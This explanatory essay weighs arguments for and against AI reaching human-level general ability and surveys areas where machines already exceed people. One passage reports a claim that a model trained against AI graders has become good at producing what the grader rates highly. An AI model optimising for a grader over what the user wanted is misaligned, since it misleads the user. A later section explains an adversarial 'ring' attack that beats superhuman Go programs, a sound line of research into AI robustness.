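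Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in a 2025 essay that this is a major obstacle to replacing human workers. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. Even the best notes would not get a beginner to play well on the first attempt.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works, which researchers call *continual learning*. But the same weights support everything the model can do, so adjusting them to suit one client's accounting system may make the model worse at French or programming, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce this effect by mixing old training material with the new, but each update then requires much more computation. A company serving millions of customers would also have to store and test a different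 version of the model for each of them.

Most of the recent progress comes from improving the notes a system keeps. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose weights are not trained on the games it has to solve. It tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about a game's rules. It then records in files which rules it has confirmed, which guesses it has ruled out, and any short programs worth reusing. The files remain available when the context window fills up. Running on a single graphics card, the system scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard.

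OpenAI has made a similar change to Codex, its programming tool. Codex used to summarise its work whenever the context window ran out, and each summary could lose details such as why an earlier repair had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the newer model can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. Much of what looked like an inability to learn was due to poor memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes, but 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

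These results cover short periods of learning. The human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so a person might learn each game in ten minutes. Notes suit this kind of learning because a game's rules fit into a few lines. They should also work for much of what an employee learns, such as which supplier is unreliable or how a manager likes reports laid out. They are less promising for learning to play the saxophone, or to recognize a bad sentence as an editor does, because experts can't put what they know into words.

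Developers can also retrain a model every few months on records of its past work, and every copy then benefits at once. People learn faster, from day to day, but no human profession can pass on experience so completely. Fixed weights are therefore a weaker obstacle than they seemed in 2025, though nobody has shown that notes and periodic retraining can match years of experience in one job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

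### Answers that nobody can check

After learning to predict text, models train further by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works very well when the checker is accurate, fast and inexpensive to run. A computer can verify a formal proof or run a program's tests in seconds, so a model can practise on millions of problems without waiting for a human.

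Many important tasks have no such checker. It may take years to learn whether a research proposal was good, and even then a good idea may have failed through bad luck. Developers can ask people or another AI system to grade the attempts, but training then rewards whatever the grader rates highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra shows the effect of this training. He finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

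If this argument is right, progress should be fastest where answers are easy to check. This is broadly what has happened, most clearly with machine-checked proofs in mathematics. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* noted that signs of practical impact outside the laboratory were also growing mainly in fields where solutions are easy to verify.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the other side of the prediction by measuring how well models judge research proposals. An AI model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers in the field scored them from one to five. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for revised judgments that the researchers were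 highly confident in. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to 77 percent and left 92 pairs.

In 60 percent of the pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Several models that excelled at other work did no better than chance.

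*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers' opinions because nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would score lower for disagreeing with them. One commenter on the paper's LessWrong post estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The models did better when the two proposals answered different questions, and Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of 74 such pairs. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up.

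Another test, in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, uses citations instead of expert opinion. It ranks papers by how quickly they are cited, and tests whether a model can predict which approaches will prove fruitful before anyone carries them out. Citations can be counted objectively, but fashionable topics and famous authors also attract them, so a model could learn to predict popularity and still have poor judgment about research.

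People also have to develop judgment from few and slow results, so good judgment is possible without a checker. But learning efficiency matters more without one, because a researcher may see the outcome of only a few dozen projects in a career. Some tasks that seem to be pure judgment can be checked. Forecasts, for example, can eventually be compared with what happened, and the best AI systems probably now match superforecasters at making them. Choosing a research direction or raising a child provides much less feedback to train on.

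### Errors that add up

LeCun has another argument, which he put forward in lectures in 2023. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, and one mistake is enough to spoil the answer. The probability that all *n* steps go right is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model has an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Over 1,000 steps, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. General work consists largely of long tasks, so on this argument a system that does well on short questions could be useless at almost everything else. LeCun concluded that the flaw can't be fixed without a major redesign.

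The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that no mistake can ever be repaired. People make mistakes constantly in long tasks and still finish them, because they notice that something is wrong and go back. Suppose the 100 steps fall into ten blocks of ten, and the system can check each block before starting the next:

- A block succeeds on the first try with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so it fails with probability 0.096.
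- If the system may try each block up to three times, all three attempts fail with probability 0.096^3, or about 0.0009.
- All ten blocks succeed with probability (1 − 0.0009)^10, or about 0.99.

Checking raises the chance of success from 37 percent to 99 percent with the same error rate per step. It adds little work, since a block needs about 1.1 attempts on average. Longer tasks require a higher limit on attempts per block, but the limit rises slowly. For 1,000 steps in 100 such blocks, allowing three attempts per block gives about a 92 percent chance of success, and allowing four gives more than 99 percent.

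Current systems do work this way. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, GPT-6 Astra could run code. According to ARC Prize, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the patrols' movements, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. A wrong belief about the patrols would therefore show up as a failed prediction before it could ruin the rest of the game. The length of task that models can complete has also kept growing, which would be very hard to explain if their errors simply multiplied.

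The calculation with retries assumes that the checker detects when a block has failed and that the attempts are independent. If the model misinterprets the user's request, it may make the same mistake three times and approve it each time. LeCun's formula is then more accurate, because undetected errors accumulate. The compounding-error argument is therefore much weaker for software, where tests catch many faults, than for a business strategy whose first mistake may not become visible for a year.

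### Which reasons still hold

Recent results have most weakened the compounding-error argument, at least as a claim about language models in general. For short tasks with fixed rules, the ARC-AGI results have also overturned the belief that machines need much more practice than people to learn an unfamiliar task. ARC Prize notes that its games are far simpler than the open-ended real world and does not regard the scores as proof of AGI. It plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027 to test whether systems can invent ideas as well as apply them.

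Moravec's paradox and the argument from fixed weights still hold in narrower forms. Machines can drive in ordinary traffic but can't yet do the housework, and they can learn on the job over a few hours but perhaps not over years. No one has yet explained why models need such enormous amounts of training data, and the TASTE results show no sign that gains in mathematics and programming carry over to judging research.

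The parts of these arguments that still hold all stem from a shortage of experience with known outcomes. A home robot has few recordings of successful chores to learn from, an AI assistant sees only one office, and an AI that judges research proposals rarely finds out which ones would have worked. A method that learned as much from each example as a child does would ease all three problems. Without one, developers will have to collect the missing experience field by field, so progress toward general ability will be uneven across fields.

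## Arguments that human-level general ability is out of reach in principle

Time and money can make up for a shortage of data or feedback, but some philosophers and scientists argue that machines also face limits that neither could remove. The oldest of these arguments starts from a theorem about arithmetic.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A *formal system* is a fixed list of axioms, with rules for deriving theorems from them that are precise enough for a machine to follow. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can handle a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that there is at least one true statement of arithmetic it cannot prove.

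For any such system S, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement". If S proved G, then G would be false, and S could prove that too, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore can't prove G. G is equivalent to that claim, so G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argued that this separates minds from machines:

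1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent, it can't produce that system's Gödel statement as a truth.
3. A human mathematician can see that the statement is true.
4. The mathematician is therefore not that machine, and the same reasoning works against any other machine.

A natural response is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas replied that this makes a different machine with its own Gödel statement. A machine with a rule for adding infinitely many Gödel statements also has one of its own.

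The argument fails at step 3. The mathematician can prove only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. Suppose a logician in 1900 had known Gödel's method and applied it to the axioms Gottlob Frege had proposed as a foundation for arithmetic. The axioms looked sound, so the logician would have declared their Gödel statement true. In 1902 Bertrand Russell told Frege that the axioms led to a contradiction. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel statement, so the statement was false.

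According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the consistency problem with Lucas before Lucas's 1961 paper. Gödel's second theorem makes the problem worse, because it shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If a person's mathematical reasoning is such a system, that person can't prove it consistent, and so can't establish the one statement that is supposed to set people apart from machines.

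Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they drop once they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But a person could hold contradictory beliefs without ever using the contradiction. Alan Turing had already answered the mathematical objection in 1950 by saying that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the same limits. In a 1947 lecture, he had also pointed out that theorems like Gödel's concern machines that never make mistakes. They do not prevent a program that sometimes errs, as people do, from asserting its own Gödel statement.

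Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that people may not know which formal system they are. Writing down a system's Gödel statement requires understanding its rules thoroughly, and the rules of a human mind may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. Benacerraf concluded that Lucas had shown only that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability, or people can't understand the system that does. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the statement. They would still have to establish that the system was consistent.

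People also have blind spots of this kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly shows that everyone else has a superior kind of mind.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and so knows that F together with the assumption "I am F" is sound. The mathematician can then see that the enlarged system's Gödel statement is true. The enlarged system can't prove that statement, even though it is supposed to capture everything the mathematician can see. Penrose concludes that no such F exists.

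Chalmers thinks the weak point is the claim that mathematicians know their reasoning is sound, which he argues leads to a contradiction. If he is right, Penrose's contradiction is no evidence against F. Past errors also count against the claim. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody exposed its flaw until 1890. Penrose distinguishes such correctable errors from truths that mathematicians regard as "unassailable", but the computer scientist Drew McDermott complains that Penrose never makes clear what counts as unassailable.

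Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees with Gödel that the theorems alone don't show that the mind is more than a machine. Gödel concluded in 1951 that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Even if Lucas's argument succeeded, it would show little about general ability, because he claimed only that minds are better than any given machine in one respect. A machine that fell short in that respect could still outdo every mathematician on the problems they work on.

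### Quantum processes in neurons

Penrose also concluded that if the mind does something no computer can, the brain must rely on physics that no computer can simulate. An ordinary computer can simulate known quantum mechanics, though often extremely slowly, so Penrose proposed new physics. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a *superposition*, a combination of several states at once, and measuring it makes it collapse into only one of them. Penrose suggests that gravity causes this collapse through a process that no computer could reproduce. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton.

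If they are right, no ordinary computer can emulate a brain, however many neurons and synapses the model includes. Their proposal is therefore an argument against the possibility of brain emulation as well as human-level AI.

The main difficulty is that superpositions are fragile. Collisions with surrounding molecules destroy them, a process called *decoherence*, and the inside of a neuron is warm and crowded. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that superpositions there could last from 10^-13 to 10^-20 seconds, a range quoted in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*. A neuron's spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, which is ten billion times longer than even the highest of these estimates.

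Hameroff, the physicist Jack Tuszynski and a colleague replied that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. They calculated a decoherence time of 10 to 100 microseconds, still at most a tenth of the length of a spike. *Quantum Models of Mind* then found a mistake in how they had treated temperature. The physicist Henry Stapp, whose paper quotes Tegmark's figures, defends a different quantum theory of mind. He accepts that decoherence leaves the brain in a mixture of essentially classical states, but holds that mental effort can still affect the brain. That may protect his own theory, but it doesn't answer the objection to quantum computing in microtubules.

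Longer-lasting superpositions would show only that neurons use quantum effects, which computers can simulate in principle. Penrose also needs the collapse of those superpositions to be something no computer could simulate, and his main reason for believing this is the argument from Gödel's theorem. As Chalmers observes, readers who reject that argument have little reason left to think the brain's physics is non-computable.

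### A proof about learning from human behaviour

A computer may be able to solve a problem in principle but need longer than the age of the universe. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program must behave as people do. They argue that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples in any realistic amount of time.

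They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as necessary from a distribution *D* of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s*, described in at most *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, at most *K* bits long, that satisfies

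Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B_s* is the set that people might show in situation *s*. The program therefore only has to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. If 5 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 0.5 percent of the time. The required improvement, ε(*n*), can be as small as 1/*n*², which is 0.01 percentage points for *n* = 100, so a success rate of 0.51 percent would be enough.

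Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is *intractable*. In complexity theory, that means no method can do it in *polynomial time*, a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Their proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives random samples of bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a guarantee that one of two things is true:

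- some efficient program of at most *k* bits gets every label right, or
- no program of that size does noticeably better than chance.

The computer has to work out which. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it several times on the labelled strings, test the resulting programs on new samples, and keep the best. If that program clearly beat chance, the first possibility would be true; otherwise, the second would be. A fast method for Ingenia's task would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, Ingenia's task is too.

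Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They argue that building separate abilities and then joining them wouldn't help, because a fast way to do both steps would be a fast way to do the whole task.

### The assumption behind the proof

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is intractable only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. Hirahara's proof also uses randomness, so the theorem needs the slightly stronger assumption that even computers making random choices can't solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes both assumptions as widely believed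 but unproven.

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a much stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, held that the NP-hard logic problem 3-SAT needs a running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The proof was machine-checked, and researchers posted simpler ones within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, separately published a subexponential-time algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. P versus NP remains open. In June 2026, a post on the blog Computational Complexity said the field lacked even a viable approach to it.

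Hirahara's theorem doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the hypothesis's refutation doesn't affect the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. Their inference that scaling up to realistic situations would take an "astronomical" amount of resources is less secure, because the theorem rules out only polynomial time. A running time of *n*^(log log *n*) isn't polynomial, but with base-2 logarithms, the exponent is only about 4.3 when *n* = 1,000,000. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a standard reason to expect NP-hard problems to take far longer than that, and its refutation removes that reason.

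### Whether human behaviour is a hard case

The more serious objection is that the theorem is not specific to human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, but a method could fail on some of them and still learn the one that people produce.

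Guerzhoy tests the reasoning by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet. The same proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet's photographs, but machines have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

The hard cases in Hirahara's paper are another reason for doubt, because they are very unusual. Their labels fit a simple rule based on whether an odd or even number of certain bits are 1. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, finds such a rule quickly, and writing it down takes only about *n* bits. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also work. If Ingenia had room for a program slightly longer than *n* bits, these cases would be easy. Learning arbitrary rules is probably hard even without a tight size limit, but the evidence for that comes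 from cryptography, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like a cipher in this respect.

Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can bring any belief to bear on any new problem, so a human-like program must handle unlimited situations. That makes the task large, but the situations could still follow patterns, just as the rules of addition fit on one page and cover infinitely many sums.

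Guerzhoy considers a better way to repair the argument. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as those that scramble passwords, can't feasibly be learned from their inputs and outputs alone. If human behaviour includes the results of such algorithms, part of it is unlearnable. He replies that people usually need pen and paper for calculations that long, and that learning may become much easier if the data includes the steps they write down. The training data may even contain code for the same algorithm. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human behaviour. His objection has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original theorem.

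Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human-level language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than accept the unlikely event. But Shulman and Bostrom's selection effect weakens this argument too. Evolution also never had to reproduce a given pattern of behaviour, so it didn't solve Ingenia's problem.

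A machine doesn't have to solve this problem to surpass people, either. Ingenia's program must choose what a person might choose, so a chess program whose moves were too good for any human player would fail. Even a sound proof that machines can't learn to imitate people wouldn't show that machines can't outperform people.

### What "no free lunch" rules out

Guerzhoy's point about structure also answers the argument from the *no free lunch* theorems. David Wolpert proved the version for learning in 1996. It shows that every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when results are averaged over all possible functions.

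Suppose two switches control a lamp. A learner has seen what happens in three of the four settings and must predict the fourth. Two of the possible wirings are:

| Wiring | Both down | Left up only | Right up only | Both up (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either switch turns the lamp on | Off | On | On | On |
| Staircase light | Off | On | On | Off |

Both wirings fit everything the learner has seen, but "on" is the right prediction for the first and "off" for the second. The three observed settings could have come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and each leaves two possible wirings that disagree about the unseen setting. Whatever rule the learner follows, it will therefore be right for 8 of the 16 possible wirings, the same as if it ignored the evidence and always predicted "on".

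That average gives all 16 wirings equal weight, but electricians don't choose wirings at random. They often fit staircase lights, so that people can use a switch at either end of the stairs. If nine out of ten lamps that match the three observations are staircase lights, a learner that predicts "off" will be right 90 percent of the time.

The equal weighting matters even more for larger problems. Twenty switches have 2^20, or 1,048,576, settings, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible wirings. Fewer than 2^1,000,000 of these, or less than one in 2^48,000, have a description shorter than a million bits. Almost all the rest are close to random lists, which no learner could predict. These near-random wirings dominate the average, which is why Yudkowsky could dismiss that average as irrelevant to a world with patterns.

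The theorem shows that no learner can be best at everything. A learner succeeds because its built-in assumptions, or *inductive bias*, suit the problems it is given. For example, the neural networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. People have inductive biases too, so if the theorem ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would also rule it out in people.

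*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* accepts that consequence. It argues that no system with finite energy, human or artificial, can be good at every computable task. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but a machine only has to beat people at the problems they can handle. The paper itself sets this as a goal. It describes a "superhuman adaptable intelligence" that could learn to exceed people at anything important they do.

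Learning still requires enough regularity in the world. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They emphasise that such surroundings are *non-ergodic*, meaning roughly that even a very long record of the past may not show everything that can happen. They also dispute that a computer can simulate any physical process, a principle on which Chalmers's emulation argument depends.

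Predicting a person or an economy exactly may well be impossible. But people deal with both competently using rough rules that sometimes fail, and a machine would need only better rules to outdo them.

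## Where machines already exceed people

For decades, machines have used better rules than people for some tasks. The longest record comes from board games, where wins and losses are clear.

### Chess, Go and self-play

Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov by 4 points to 2 in 1996 and beat him by 3.5 to 2.5 the next year. It worked through the possible moves, the replies to each and the replies to those, examining about 200 million positions a second. At the end of each line, it scored the position with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with a grandmaster's help. It worked back from these scores to rate each available move, assuming that both sides would choose their best moves.

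This method works badly for Go, where a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means examining about 3.9 billion lines in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Nobody could write a good formula for scoring a Go position, either.

AlphaGo learned to score positions from records of human games and then from games against itself. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 games to 1 in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero did without the human games. Silver and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, gave it only the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Before each move, the program builds up a tree of possible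 continuations:

1. From the current position, it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average value that the move has led to so far. The other is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
2. It repeats this choice down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
3. The network estimates the value of that position.
4. The program adds the estimate to the average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.
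5. After several hundred rounds, it plays one of the moves it has tried most often.

The bonus is roughly *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number spent on this move. Suppose that after 100 rounds, move A has *P* = 0.6, *n* = 80 and an average value of 0.10. Its average plus bonus is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B has *P* = 0.1, *n* = 4 and an average value of 0.05, which gives 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25. The search therefore tries B next, although A looks better so far. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A.

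Self-play turns these searches into training data. The program plays both sides and records, for each position, how often the search tried each move and which side eventually won. Training then moves the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its value estimates towards the actual results. The network plays better with the search than without it, so it always has a slightly stronger player to copy, and as the network improves, so does the next search.

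After four hours of training, AlphaZero outplayed Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time, though thousands of specialised chips generated its practice games. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

Chess players measure such differences with Elo ratings. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

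A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equally rated players each expect 0.5 per game, and a player rated 400 points higher expects about 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so *E* = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the weaker player can expect one point, which might be two draws and no wins. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and the best programs have ratings above 3,600, so the gap is about 800 points. But the programs earned their ratings by playing other programs, so the comparison is rough.

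### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Elo ratings also assume that strength is consistent, so that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe an exception. They trained a program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, a free Go program that uses methods like AlphaZero's and is much stronger than any professional. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it.

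The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In Go, a group dies when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A person can learn the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot.

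KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring. A human professional who lost this way would presumably watch for rings in the next game.

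KataGo is still far better than any person at Go as people normally play it. But almost every figure for superhuman performance is an average over ordinary cases, and a system with an excellent average can fail badly when an opponent looks for its weaknesses or when it meets a situation unlike its training.

### Proteins, hurricanes and physics calculations

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a contest called CASP, held every two years, research groups predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that in the 2020 contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold placed the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 angstroms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best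 method's error was 2.8 angstroms.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures. It also compares versions of the same protein from different species. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other.

In that contest, AlphaFold beat other scientists' programs, because nobody can predict a protein's shape by eye. The better-known comparison is with laboratory measurement. AlphaFold is often nearly as accurate and is much faster. But a single predicted shape leaves out a lot of biology, because many proteins change shape as they work and some stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

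Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center also consult several computer models, which since June 2025 have included AI models, before they issue an official forecast. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) compared the official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's model for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths up to 30 percent better at five days, and their strength about as well. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

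The center ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools, so its forecasters were also using AI. On these figures, they would have predicted the paths better by copying the model. But the figures cover only part of one season, which contains few storms, so one unusual storm can change the average a lot. Forecasters also have to explain the danger to the public, and the average error in a storm's position doesn't measure how well they do that.

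Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) tested a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a well-defined answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers had looked wrong at first, but the mistakes were in the human solutions.

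No physicist took the same test under the same conditions, so the day an expert would need is an estimate. The test had only 50 problems, so the model's true success rate on such calculations could be as low as about 90 percent, which would still be extremely good for work this cheap. More importantly, the comparison leaves out the time physicists had already spent deciding which calculations were worth doing and stating them precisely, which can take much longer than a day.

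### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because no person has solved them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 such problems and, in early October 2026, published results on 372. OpenAI counts 63 percent of those results as full solutions, which is about 6 percent of the problems posed. It soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

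The best-known conjectures were settled over the next two months. On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. It covers every dimension; mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

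On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, gives the background. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* equals

1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

The hypothesis is that wherever the function is zero, apart from *s* = −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of *s* is 1/2. These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a smooth estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the usual estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

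Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. As recently as July, the forecasting site Metaculus was predicting a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it was predicting one around 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

On December 2, Anthropic published Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space keeps its axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also keeps some smaller subspace in place. Claude constructed one that doesn't. OpenAI released its papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture two days later. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes the counterexample,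 a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure.

### How a proof checker confirms a result

Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a computer program that checks proofs, so nobody could have read it in the ordinary way. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, and the four-colour theorem now has such a proof.

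Lean's small core program, the *kernel*, must accept every step of a proof, but acceptance alone isn't enough. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists questions that someone has to answer first.

**Does the formal statement match the theorem?** Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. It looks right but is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0 + 0 = 0. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The invariant subspace problem needed the same check, because mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace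 problem* (2026) traced the definitions in Anthropic's code and confirmed that they describe a Hilbert space.

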